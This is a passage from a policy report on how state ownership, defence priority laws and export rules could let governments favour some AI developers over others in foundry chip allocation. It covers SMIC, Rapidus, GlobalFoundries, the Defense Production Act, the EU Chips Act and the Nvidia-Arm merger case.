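Prices are rising for everyone. Zhao told analysts in August that SMIC's prices were far below those of the leading foundries and that it needed to negotiate "fairer pricing". According to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and Hua Hong 102.8% of its stated capacity. But each figure covers all of a company's factories, and Zhao attributed the surge mainly to power-management and other supporting chips for AI data centres, so the figures are little help in judging how scarce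 accelerator wafers are.

### What SMIC no longer discloses

SMIC publishes little about its advanced chips. It no longer reports revenue by process generation, and its sales breakdown has categories for smartphones, computers and cars but none for AI. The 2025 annual report and the 2026 interim report each list seven research projects. None involves a process newer than 28 nanometres, which is several generations older than the process SMIC uses for Huawei. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly call any of its factories "advanced".

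Sanctions are the most likely reason. The United States put SMIC on its trade blacklist in 2020 and moved some affiliated companies into a stricter category in 2024. US equipment rules are also stricter for factories that make advanced chips, so a factory that SMIC publicly described as advanced could lose supplies that one making older types of chips can still get. SMIC has not given this as its reason, but it warns investors that tighter controls could disrupt its supply of equipment, parts and software.

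SMIC does not name its customers either, though that is less unusual, since TSMC also withholds their names. SMIC reports that its largest customer provided 8.0% of revenue in 2025, or about $746 million, and that its five largest together provided 35.8%. The largest customer's spending allows a rough check on the capacity estimates, assuming that this customer was Huawei and that it took 43% of the advanced wafers. If SMIC made 45,000 advanced wafers a month, Huawei paid about $3,200 for each, only about 1.6 times SMIC's average price for a wafer of that size. If SMIC made 20,000, Huawei paid about $7,200 for each, which is more plausible for SMIC's best process.

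The check only slightly favours the lower estimate. The 43% is for 2026, and SMIC may not have reached 45,000 wafers a month until the end of 2025. Huawei could also order through several companies that SMIC counts as separate customers, in which case the 8.0% would be a poor measure of how much Huawei buys.

Stock exchange rules require SMIC to disclose sales to companies connected with its main shareholders, which could reveal one kind of favouritism. In 2025 it sold $17 million of goods and services to CICT's subsidiary Datang and related companies, less than half the agreed limit. SMIC's independent directors reviewed these sales and confirmed that the terms were commercial. Huawei is not among SMIC's disclosed shareholders, so SMIC does not have to publish similar information about its sales to Huawei or their terms.

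## Government control of Rapidus and GlobalFoundries

Japan's government has supplied most of the share capital of Rapidus, a start-up foundry in Hokkaido, but has chosen to limit its votes and relies on a golden share to veto certain decisions. Abu Dhabi's government controls the American foundry GlobalFoundries by owning most of the shares through its investment company, Mubadala. Both governments have more formal power over a foundry than the United States gets from its passive stake in Intel and the warrant that discourages Intel from selling its factories.

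### Who paid for Rapidus

Eight companies founded Rapidus in 2022 with 7.3 billion yen. It is developing a 2-nanometre process with IBM and plans to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. The state invests through the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which belongs to the economy and industry ministry, METI.

In February 2026, the IPA bought 100 billion yen of Rapidus shares and 32 companies bought another 167.6 billion yen (Rapidus, 2026). The IPA added 150 billion yen in June (Argus Media, *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project*, 2026), which brought the total to 424.95 billion yen (Evertiq, *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round*, 2026). The IPA had paid 59% of that total. The public share is slightly higher because Rapidus counts the government-affiliated Development Bank of Japan as a private investor.

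The state's research funding for Rapidus is much larger than its investment in the company's shares. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) gives limits for this funding of 1.72 trillion yen for fiscal years 2022 to 2025 and 632 billion yen for 2026, together more than nine times what the IPA has paid for shares. Rapidus needs over 7 trillion yen in total and hopes to borrow at least 2 trillion of that with government guarantees. Its managers would therefore have to take officials' wishes seriously even if the state had no votes.

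As a condition of the support, Rapidus must protect its core technology and try to find Japanese suppliers and customers. Parliament has to approve new money each year, and officials check the company's progress before paying.

### Why the state limited its votes

| Type of state shareholding | In normal times | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | 11.5% of votes | Same votes |
| Non-voting shares | No votes | Convertible, raising the state's total to about 60% |
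| Golden share | Veto over 13 kinds of decision | Same veto |

The IPA can hold at most one percentage point more of the votes than the largest private shareholder, however many shares it buys. It has 11.5% of the votes, which implies that the largest private shareholder has about 10.5%.

The Industrial Structure Council, which advises METI, gave two reasons for the limit in its November 2025 report. It wanted Rapidus to make decisions quickly, and it worried that political, diplomatic and geopolitical concerns about a state shareholder could make it harder for Rapidus to win customers and raise money. Intel had warned investors of much the same problem, but Japan designed its shareholding to avoid it.

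The state can convert its non-voting shares into voting shares if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, if its top managers are unable to work for a long time, or if it commits fraud, breaks the law, seriously breaches a contract or lies to the government. Officials must first consult the company and find no real prospect of improvement. The state would then hold 60% of the votes and could elect directors by itself, but it would need support from some private shareholders for changes that require a two-thirds vote.

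New directors could change which customers Rapidus serves. A foundry close to insolvency would probably accept almost any lawful order, but if the government rescued Rapidus, it might see that as a reason to reserve capacity for Japanese companies.

### What the golden share can block

The 13 decisions include dissolving or merging the company, selling an important part of the business, issuing shares and approving share transfers. The state can also veto the appointment or dismissal of directors whenever a private shareholder has at least 5% of the votes, as one now apparently does. Most of these powers would help stop a foreign takeover, and none refers explicitly to customers' orders.

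The most important one for customers covers contracts with third parties that involve core technology and could significantly affect the business. Core technology means unpublished technology central to making the chips. An ordinary wafer order probably isn't covered, because the customer supplies a design and receives chips without learning how Rapidus makes them. A licence like the one Intel is thought to be giving Terafab would almost certainly be covered, and an agreement to develop a process together might be too.

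An AI developer that wanted to secure capacity by buying new Rapidus shares or building a joint factory could also need the state's consent. The veto could therefore affect which developers form the closest relationships with Rapidus, and those developers may get earlier or larger allocations in a shortage. Officials can only use the veto to block a deal, not to order Rapidus to serve a particular developer, though they could offer to approve one deal in return for a favour elsewhere.

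Rapidus said in February that the golden share would not affect everyday business decisions and was meant to protect the company if economic security problems arose, according to Japan Today's *Japanese gov't owns 11% voting rights in Rapidus*. The council recommended that the government publish criteria for using its votes and veto. Clear criteria, especially ones that defined which contracts involve core technology, would help customers judge whether a large contract was at risk.

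### What officials know about Rapidus's customers

During the selection process, the council's experts heard about specific negotiations with prospective customers. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a public summary of the company's plan, omits these details to protect Rapidus's competitive position. The council also told the government to keep monitoring sales and marketing and to report to an expert committee at least every three months.

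Japanese officials thus have an established way to learn about a foundry's customers, while Intel's briefings to the US Commerce Department appear to be voluntary. The council warned officials to handle the information very carefully because a leak could harm Rapidus. A leak could also expose an AI developer's chip plans.

### Shareholders that may become customers

Several of Rapidus's private shareholders could use its chips. They include Fujitsu, NEC, NTT, IBM Japan and SoftBank in computing and telecoms, Sony and Canon in electronics, and Toyota, Honda and Denso in the car industry. SoftBank's parent company is a major investor in OpenAI, so SoftBank has an indirect interest in that AI developer.

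The companies that invested in Rapidus might expect priority in return, but some of them compete with one another, and none has enough votes to control Rapidus. Toyota would presumably object if Honda got all the wafers, and both would lose money on their shares if Rapidus drove away larger foreign customers.

Rapidus has announced partnerships with the AI chip designers Tenstorrent and Preferred Networks, but it had no committed volume customers in July (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026). By April, it was talking to more than 60 companies, most of them foreign, and had reached the stage of rough price estimates with about ten (METI, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について*, 2026). It is first seeking orders from companies that design custom chips for AI data centres.

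There is no sign that Rapidus has favoured Japanese customers, but it has had no production capacity to divide among customers. The company expects worldwide supply of 2-nanometre chips to fall 10% to 30% short of demand in fiscal 2030. If that happens, the instruction to seek Japanese customers could conflict with Rapidus's need for large orders from abroad.

### Mubadala's control of GlobalFoundries

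Mubadala owned 81% of GlobalFoundries at the end of 2025, according to GlobalFoundries' *Form 20-F*, its annual report to US regulators. After a share sale in May, Mubadala held 73% (Mubadala, 2026). The US government held 3% when it agreed in October to take another 4%. If GlobalFoundries issues new shares for this, Mubadala's holding will fall to about 70%.

Mubadala can nominate a majority of GlobalFoundries' directors, and those directors choose the chairman. GlobalFoundries also needs Mubadala's consent to replace the chief executive, borrow more than $200 million outside certain exceptions, make large acquisitions or materially change the nature of its business. It does not need consent to choose customers, but an owner that can replace the chief executive has little need for a separate right over that choice. The current chief executive, Tim Breen, came on secondment from Mubadala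 and became a GlobalFoundries employee in January 2025.

Mubadala also has information rights, which the US government lacks at Intel. Mubadala may share what it learns with its directors, staff, advisers and lenders if they keep it confidential.

GlobalFoundries warns investors that Mubadala's interests may conflict with its own and those of other shareholders. Its examples concern takeovers and share sales, not customers. A committee of independent directors reviews related-party transactions, but these would probably not include a sale to an AI developer in which Mubadala owned only a few per cent.

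GlobalFoundries' warnings about the US government mostly concern export controls, grants and the extra compliance rules for sales to government bodies. Grants can come with restrictions on its business and may have to be repaid. The company has also accidentally broken export or customs rules. These violations led to warnings or small penalties and put it in default on some loans until the lenders granted waivers. It therefore has a strong reason to turn away customers whose legal status is doubtful, whatever Mubadala wants.

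US rules generally require foreign-owned companies that do classified work to limit their owners' access to that work. These limits protect defence secrets but would not automatically protect a commercial customer's designs.

### What GlobalFoundries makes for AI data centres

GlobalFoundries does not make leading-edge AI processors. It stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018, and its most advanced process is 12-nanometre. An AI developer that lost access to TSMC could not move production of its accelerators to GlobalFoundries.

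GlobalFoundries makes parts that AI data centres need. It reported growing demand for its silicon photonics, which sends data between machines as light, and for silicon germanium, a material used in the fast electronics around those links (GlobalFoundries, 2026). It has also bought a business that designs voltage regulators, which control the power reaching a processor.

In October, GlobalFoundries agreed to supply TSMC with $2 billion of silicon interposers, the thin layers that connect processor and memory dies inside a package (Combs (2026), in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement*). Large-scale production should begin in 2028. TSMC will decide who gets the finished packages. But manufacturers often design an interposer for one product, so GlobalFoundries may be able to work out whose chips a delay would affect.

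### Priority for American and Japanese customers

GlobalFoundries will also run up to two new factories in New York State. Japan is providing up to $21 billion for them under its trade deal with the United States, and the US government and Japanese investors will own them jointly. Breen told Reuters that GlobalFoundries "would like to give priority to U.S. and Japanese customers", according to The Korea Times' *Japan to invest up to $21 billion in two US chip factories* (2026). The first customers should include Apple and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. Breen expected companies from other countries to get some of the output, but the allocation was not final.

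The head of a foundry has publicly linked priority to customers' nationality, which is unusually direct evidence of preference. The preference matches the nationality of the factories' owners, so making a foreign customer with an equally good order wait longer would depart from merchant neutrality. The two governments could reply that without their deal, the factories would not exist and nobody would get the extra chips.

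The effect on AI developers is likely to be small. The first factory should start production in 2029 and eventually process about 900,000 wafers a year, according to CNA's *Japan to invest $21 billion in up to two GlobalFoundries chip factories*. It will not make leading-edge processors, and a preference for American companies does not favor OpenAI over Anthropic. But suppliers to a European or Korean developer could have to wait longer for parts.

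The US government will have a bigger financial interest in these factories than in GlobalFoundries itself, where it has a 7% stake. It will receive half of the factories' available cash flow at first and 90% once payments reach an agreed level. As with the Big Fund's stake in SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary, the parent company's shareholder list doesn't reliably show who profits from a particular factory.

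### Abu Dhabi's stakes in AI developers

Abu Dhabi has invested in several competing AI developers, partly through MGX, an AI investment company set up in 2024 with Mubadala as a founding partner. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, is MGX's vice-chairman. MGX invested in OpenAI and xAI in late 2024 and helped lead a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Its xAI investment presumably became a stake in SpaceX when xAI and SpaceX merged. MGX is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle.

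A Mubadala affiliate agreed in March 2024 to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The current sizes of most of these stakes are not public.

Owning shares in rival AI developers can weaken a government's motive to favour one of them. Suppose Abu Dhabi held 2% of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and either could earn a $10 million profit from a scarce batch of parts. Abu Dhabi's share would be $200,000 whichever developer got them. If it instead held 3% of OpenAI and 1% of Anthropic, it would earn $200,000 more when the parts went to OpenAI. A developer in which Abu Dhabi owned no shares would be at a disadvantage to both, much like a developer left out of the proposed US stakes in AI developers.

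Mubadala's large stake in GlobalFoundries also discourages favouritism that costs the foundry money. Based on its May holding, Mubadala would lose about 73 cents for every dollar of profit the foundry gave up. With a 2% stake in the favoured developer, Abu Dhabi would benefit overall only if that developer gained more than $36 for each of those dollars. This could happen in a severe shortage, because a cheap missing part can hold up an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. If two developers offered the same price, favouring one would cost GlobalFoundries nothing, so Mubadala's stake would not discourage it.

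Investing in rival developers offers less protection when the owner wants something other than profit. Abu Dhabi is part of the United Arab Emirates, which needs US export licences to fill its own data centres with advanced accelerators. If the US government wanted to make it harder for a developer to get parts, Abu Dhabi might accept a loss on its shares in that developer to protect the licences. No evidence has emerged that US officials have asked for this or that Mubadala has influenced which customers GlobalFoundries serves.

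No AI developer has publicly accused GlobalFoundries of holding back parts, either. Most would find it hard to tell, because they get these parts inside equipment from other companies. If GlobalFoundries delayed an order, the developer would probably see only a late delivery from its network supplier.

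## Laws that let governments reorder the queue for chips

Mubadala can influence GlobalFoundries because it owns most of the company, but a US defence contractor can move ahead of the foundry's other customers by placing a priority-rated order, even if it owns no shares. The United States has had a system for such orders since 1950, and the European Union adopted a narrower one in 2023. Congress has also debated the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American buyers of AI chips ahead of Chinese ones.

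### Who can place a rated order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence work first. For most industrial goods, including chips, presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which also holds the government's Intel shares. Commerce lets the Pentagon and certain other agencies give their own orders priority ratings. The detailed rules are in the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Commerce amended them in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (Federal Register, 2024), but made only small wording changes to the sections on accepting and scheduling orders.

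An order qualifies for a rating only if it supports a programme that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has approved. The programme need not be military, because the legal definition of "national defense" includes space, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. An AI developer can rate an order only if it holds a rated order itself or has permission from Commerce or another authorised agency, however badly it needs the chips.

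There are two ratings, DO and DX. DO orders rank ahead of all unrated orders, and DX orders rank ahead of both, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*. Most rated orders are DO, since the Pentagon keeps DX for a few top-priority programmes. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive that outranks either.

### What a foundry must do with a rated order

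A foundry must accept a rated order even if commercial customers have booked all its capacity, and it must delay their orders if necessary. It may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. If it can't meet the delivery date even by delaying commercial orders, it must reject the order but offer the earliest date it can manage.

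The foundry may still refuse a buyer that won't accept its usual payment terms, or an order for something it doesn't make. A company that makes an accelerator only for its own use may also refuse to supply it if it has sold none for two years.

The foundry has to rearrange production only if it would otherwise miss the delivery date. The buyer must name a specific date rather than "as soon as possible", and may not ask for more than it needs or for delivery earlier than it needs. If two rated orders of the same rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. The rules allow goods already in production to be diverted, but a wafer that carries one customer's circuits cannot be turned into another customer's chips. In practice, a foundry would delay commercial wafers and give their machine time to the defence order.

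The rating also passes down the supply chain. *Extension of priority ratings* (eCFR, 2026), a federal regulation, uses chips as its example. A company with a DO-rated order for a navigation system must put the same rating on its order for the semiconductors inside. The chip designer then passes the rating to its foundry, which passes it to its own suppliers.

This chain generally stops at the US border. A rated order could apply to TSMC's factories in Arizona but would not bind its factories and packaging plants in Taiwan, so a chip designer could get its wafers early and still have to wait for finished chips.

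### AI services and the limits of a rating

A developer that sells AI services to the Pentagon would get less help from these rules than one that sells it hardware. A contractor can automatically use its rating to buy parts that go into the product it delivers, but it needs specific permission to use a rating for production equipment. The rules define production equipment as capital equipment used to make goods or provide services that lasts more than a year and costs at least $2,500.

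An accelerator in a developer's own data centre seems to fit that definition. If so, a rated contract to deliver servers containing accelerators would move a developer up Nvidia's queue, but a developer with a rated contract to run a model for the Pentagon would also need the permission. If officials granted it to one developer and not another, they would be choosing who got chips first.

The limit on equipment applies to chipmakers too. A foundry cannot normally use its customers' ratings to get new machines sooner or to expand a factory, so rated orders mostly change who gets the existing supply.

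### Protection from customers' claims

A customer whose chips arrive late can ordinarily sue for breach of contract, but Section 707 of the Act protects the supplier from damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. A supplier that wilfully ignores a rated order commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

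During the Covid pandemic, rated orders disrupted a drug company that relied on a contract manufacturer, much as a chip designer relies on a foundry. Horizon Therapeutics depended on Catalent to make Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020, rated orders for Covid vaccines took over Catalent's production slots. Horizon's sales of Tepezza fell from $344 million that quarter to about $2 million the next, although neither company had done anything wrong. An AI chip designer that used only one foundry could be just as exposed, at least for products it had not stockpiled.

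### Allocation orders

Besides moving individual orders up the queue, Commerce can issue allocation orders. These can require a supplier to reserve capacity for future rated orders, limit how much of a material goes to a particular use, or specify whom the supplier may sell to. Under the eCFR's *Allocation Actions* (2026), Commerce should use them only when supply is insufficient and rated orders either would not solve the problem or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers.

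To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the government must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. It must also find that it cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing civilian buyers appreciable hardship.

Allocation orders were very rare for decades, but Commerce issued one in August 2026. The order requires American sellers of tungsten scrap and black mass, a powder of valuable metals from shredded batteries, to sell all their monthly output to US buyers unless they get an exception, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Commerce also asked for comments on whether to add more materials, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.

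The order shows that the administration is willing to use the Act to put every American buyer ahead of every foreign one, although it does not cover chips. In principle, Commerce could do the same with AI accelerators. Commerce would first need to find that the shortage threatened defence, and American data centres' need for more chips would probably not be enough. Chipmakers would also object much more strongly than scrap dealers, because they would lose some of their largest markets.

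### Past uses for chips and AI

The Pentagon puts ratings on most of its contracts, so rated orders for defence chips are routine. Some of Intel's Secure Enclave work may be rated too, though its terms are secret. No rated order is publicly known to have moved one AI developer ahead of another.

US administrations have used or threatened to use other parts of the Act on AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Carrying out that threat would have tested whether the power to demand priority for a product includes the power to demand a different product. The rules let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply,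 so Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act, including the priority system, will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The previous deadline was 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress extended the deadline in a stopgap funding bill, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

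Another short extension of the Act seems likely. Representative Joe Courtney said on 5 December that Congress would probably extend the stopgap budget law into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. That bill could again include an extension of the Act.

The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that a lapse prevents agencies from issuing new rated contracts or adding ratings to unrated ones, but that they can arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts they have already awarded. A foundry would therefore still have rated orders in its queue after a lapse. It would also still be protected from its other customers'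 claims, because Section 707 does not expire.

A longer-term bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The bill would let the president use the priority powers only in response to a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president can now use them whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

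The new condition might not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would set a firmer limit. The government could control the civilian distribution of a material for no more than a year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that defence required it.

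### An example with three developers

Suppose a foundry can make 30,000 wafers a month, and developers A, B and C order 20,000, 12,000 and 8,000. The orders add up to 40,000, so if the foundry divides its output in proportion to the orders, each developer gets 75% of what it ordered.

The Pentagon then places a rated order for 6,000 wafers, to be delivered within the month. That leaves 24,000 for the developers, or 60% of their orders, so each loses a fifth of its previous supply.

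The result depends on how the Pentagon buys the chips. If it buys them through C as an addition to C's own order, A and B get as many wafers as if the Pentagon had ordered directly. C handles 10,800 wafers but passes 6,000 of them to the Pentagon. C may still benefit from the extra revenue and more experience with the process.

But C may already have planned to serve the Pentagon from its original 8,000 wafers. In that case, 6,000 of them become rated and 2,000 remain in the ordinary queue. The foundry then has 24,000 wafers for unrated orders of 34,000, so it can fill about 71% of those orders.

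| | Wafers ordered | No rated order | Separate defence order | 6,000 of C's wafers become rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 14,100 |
| Developer B | 12,000 | 9,000 | 7,200 | 8,500 |
| Developer C | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 7,400 |
| Pentagon, ordering directly | – | – | 6,000 | – |

C now gets 93% of its order, while A and B get 71% of theirs. Without the rating, C would have received 6,000 wafers and needed all of them for the Pentagon. The rating leaves C about 1,400 wafers for its own business that would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

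The rules prevent C from gaining more than this. C must list its rated and unrated wafers separately, and the foundry may give priority only to the rated ones. If the foundry wrongly put all 8,000 of C's wafers first, A would get 13,750 and B 8,250. A and B would find this hard to detect if C used the same chip design for both kinds of customer.

C could also deliver chips to the Pentagon from its own stock and then place a DO-rated order within 90 days to replace them. A developer with a large stock and a defence contract can therefore get priority when it restocks, even though it already had enough chips for the Pentagon.

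### The European Chips Act

The EU's system starts only in a crisis. Under the Chips Act of 2023, chip shortages must be severe enough to stop the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors such as energy, health, defence and digital infrastructure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the crisis stage, and the Council, which represents the member states, decides whether to activate it. The crisis stage can last up to 12 months and can be extended.

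During a crisis the Commission can order certain factories to make chips for critical sectors first. The duty applies only to chipmakers that accepted it as a condition of public aid and to factories that have applied for special EU status as "integrated production facilities", whose owners make their own chips, or "open EU foundries", which make chips for other companies. A European chipmaker therefore takes on this duty in return for support, while an American one has it even if it has never received a grant.

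The Commission must show that an order is necessary and proportionate, and the buyer must pay a fair price. A factory can ask for a review if it lacks the capacity or if the order would cause it particular hardship. As in the United States, a factory that obeys is not liable to the customers it keeps waiting. If a factory refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day it does not comply.

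A company could receive conflicting orders from the United States and the European Union. To get the special status, it must assure the European Commission that foreign governments' demands will not prevent it from meeting its European obligations. An American foundry with a factory in Europe might struggle to give that assurance.

The EU did not activate the crisis stage in late 2025, when a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments over the chipmaker Nexperia interrupted supplies to carmakers. A shortage of AI accelerators would be even less likely to qualify, since delaying a developer's training run does not shut down a hospital or a power grid. The Commission also has few relevant chips it could order. Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official, told Science|Business that processors, AI accelerators and memory are "exactly the three categories of semiconductors that we don't have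 in Europe". TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, for example, will make chips no finer than 12 nanometres.

In June 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the law with the Chips Act 2.0, set out in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to Euronews (2026), a draft would have let the Commission organise joint purchasing and request priority orders from publicly subsidised factories. The draft would also have asked companies to share more information and clarified the steps for declaring a crisis. The formal proposal includes powers to request information, issue priority orders and organise joint purchasing, according to the legislative tracker BILL.

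The current law already has versions of all three, and Chastanet said that most of its instruments would stay the same. The change could matter more if every subsidised factory became subject to priority orders without having agreed to them. EU institutions hope to adopt the new law in the second quarter of 2027. If it brings advanced chip production to Europe, the crisis powers will become more relevant to AI developers.

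### The GAIN AI Act

Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren promoted the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Before exporting advanced AI chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a seller would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving foreign buyers better terms.

The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. The House version did not have it, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

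In the earlier example, suppose B is Chinese and A and C are American. Sharing in proportion to orders gives B 9,000 wafers. If the foundry had to serve Americans first, A and C would get all 28,000 they ordered and B would get the remaining 2,000. This overstates the bill's direct effect on foundries, because the bill applied to exports of finished chips. But a chip designer that could not export would have to change its wafer orders too.

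Supporters argued that American start-ups and universities should not have to wait while chips went to a strategic rival. Anthropic backed the bill, and Microsoft and Amazon reportedly did too. All three buy large numbers of accelerators, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome in addition to any security concerns.

Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Jensen Huang also argued that the bill would hurt the United States more than the now-cancelled AI Diffusion Rule.

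Nvidia's argument about supply is weaker now that it has reported shortages, but blocking an export does not always give an American buyer the chip it wants. The H200 that Nvidia sold to China uses an older manufacturing process than Rubin, so TSMC could not simply switch a production line from one to the other. The two chips do compete for high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and an American developer that could not get Rubin might accept an H200.

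The licence conditions Commerce set for Nvidia's China sales in January 2026 have a similar aim, but Commerce can change its own rules more easily than Congress can change a law. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China much as it can block arms sales. The bill would not give American buyers a right to the chips.

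### Published priority and informal pressure

A published priority system seems less harmful to a foundry's neutrality among its customers than a private request from an official. Every customer can read the rules in advance and plan for the risk. The buyer has to pay the normal price, and the foundry does not have to guess what officials want. A supplier that thinks an order is improper can ask the Commerce Department for an exception and appeal if the department refuses.

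Informal requests have none of these limits and can work just as well. When governments asked TSMC for more car chips in 2021, it moved capacity without a legal order. In the United States, the law may even protect companies that comply with such requests. During the Vietnam War, officials informally pressed McDonnell Douglas to put military work first, and Eastern Air Lines sued over the late delivery of its jets. A federal appeals court ruled in 1976 that the Defense Production Act could excuse delays caused by such pressure, not only by formal rated orders.

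The priority rules are public, but the orders usually are not, so a developer whose wafers are late cannot easily check whether a rated order displaced them. The rules also do not specify which commercial customers must wait. In the example, the foundry could take all 6,000 wafers from C, leaving it with nothing, while A and B kept their full 15,000 and 9,000. American commercial law generally requires a seller in this position to divide what is left fairly and reasonably, but C would need to see the foundry's order book to prove that the foundry had not done so.

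A rated order for defence chips does little harm to neutrality if the foundry spreads the loss evenly, because the reason for the order is unrelated to any developer's politics. The harm is greater when officials decide which developer will supply the Pentagon. While its supply chain risk designation stands, Anthropic has little chance of being developer C, so it could lose wafers to a competitor's rated order but would rarely have one of its own.

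## Safeguards used when an owner or government could favour some customers

Few rules limit what officials can ask of a foundry as shareholders, although priority laws restrict their demands as regulators. Competition authorities have dealt with a similar problem when a supplier's new owner competes with the supplier's customers. The US and British governments also had to decide how to manage large shareholdings after the 2008 financial crisis. A chip supplier could use safeguards from both cases, although some worked poorly.

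### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British processor designer, from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm sold no chips. It licensed its technology to more than a thousand companies and had a reputation as the "Switzerland" of the industry, according to Constantine Cannon's *FTC seeks to maintain the neutrality of the Switzerland*. Some of those companies competed with Nvidia. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, sued to stop the purchase in December 2021.

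The FTC argued that if Nvidia bought Arm, it would be able to foreclose its rivals, because they built their chips around Arm's technology. The FTC also argued that Nvidia would have an incentive to do so, which depended on Nvidia earning more from hurting its rivals than Arm would lose in licence fees. Skadden's *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021) quotes the complaint's claim that Nvidia's gains were "likely to be larger than the profits from continuing to neutrally license".

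Suppose Nvidia owned Arm, and Arm earned $2 on each chip a rival sold while Nvidia made $50 on each of its own. If Arm refused the rival a licence and the rival lost 100 sales, Arm would lose $200. Winning five of those sales would earn Nvidia $250, more than covering the loss.

This test works less well for a government shareholder, which might accept a loss to punish a company or help an ally. Competition law also mainly covers conduct that harms competition in a market. If a foundry dropped one of many AI developers to please an official, the market might remain competitive, and the developer could have no case.

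Arm's customers told it about unreleased products because they needed its help to design and test them. In its announcement of the lawsuit, the FTC (2021) also said that Nvidia would gain access to this information, that customers would stop trusting Arm, and that Arm might drop useful new features that threatened Nvidia's business. A foundry's customers could have the same three worries about an owner that competes with them.

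Nvidia replied that it wanted more companies to use Arm's designs. Its GPUs work alongside central processors, so it expected to sell more GPUs if Arm-based processors became common in data centres. This argument was weaker for networking chips and driver-assistance systems, where the FTC said Nvidia competed directly with Arm's customers. Nvidia also said that customers could switch to other designs and that Arm's existing contracts protected them.

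Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021) describes eight commitments the companies had offered to regulators. A separate company would license Arm's processor designs everywhere except China, so that Nvidia would not negotiate with its own rivals. The main commitments match the five parts of equal terms.

| Part of equal terms | What the companies offered | What remained uncertain |
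|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Licences for all companies | How this would work in China |
| Price | Non-discriminatory terms for new licences | Who would decide whether two customers were comparable |
| Place in the queue | Access at "substantially the same time" as Nvidia's own designers | How long a delay this allowed |
| Technical support | At least the level Arm already provided | Whether Nvidia's designers could get more |
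| Confidentiality | A barrier that let only anonymous or combined data reach Nvidia | Whether Nvidia could identify large customers from such data |

The other commitments covered seats on a technical advisory board, publication of changes to Arm's instruction set, and compatibility with products from Nvidia's competitors. None of the eight provided for an outside monitor. No court tested them, because Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022 and the FTC dismissed its complaint.

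Arm has since become less neutral, although Nvidia never acquired it. In March 2026 it launched its own data-centre processor, and the FTC is reportedly investigating whether it denies rivals licences or gives them worse designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *US FTC reportedly launches antitrust probe into Arm*. Free Malaysia Today's *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026) reports that the chip designer Qualcomm had already complained to the European Commission and that South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul offices in 2025. Arm calls Qualcomm's allegations baseless. A customer that relies on a supplier's business model for equal treatment therefore also needs a promise that still holds if the model changes.

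### The information barrier at Broadcom

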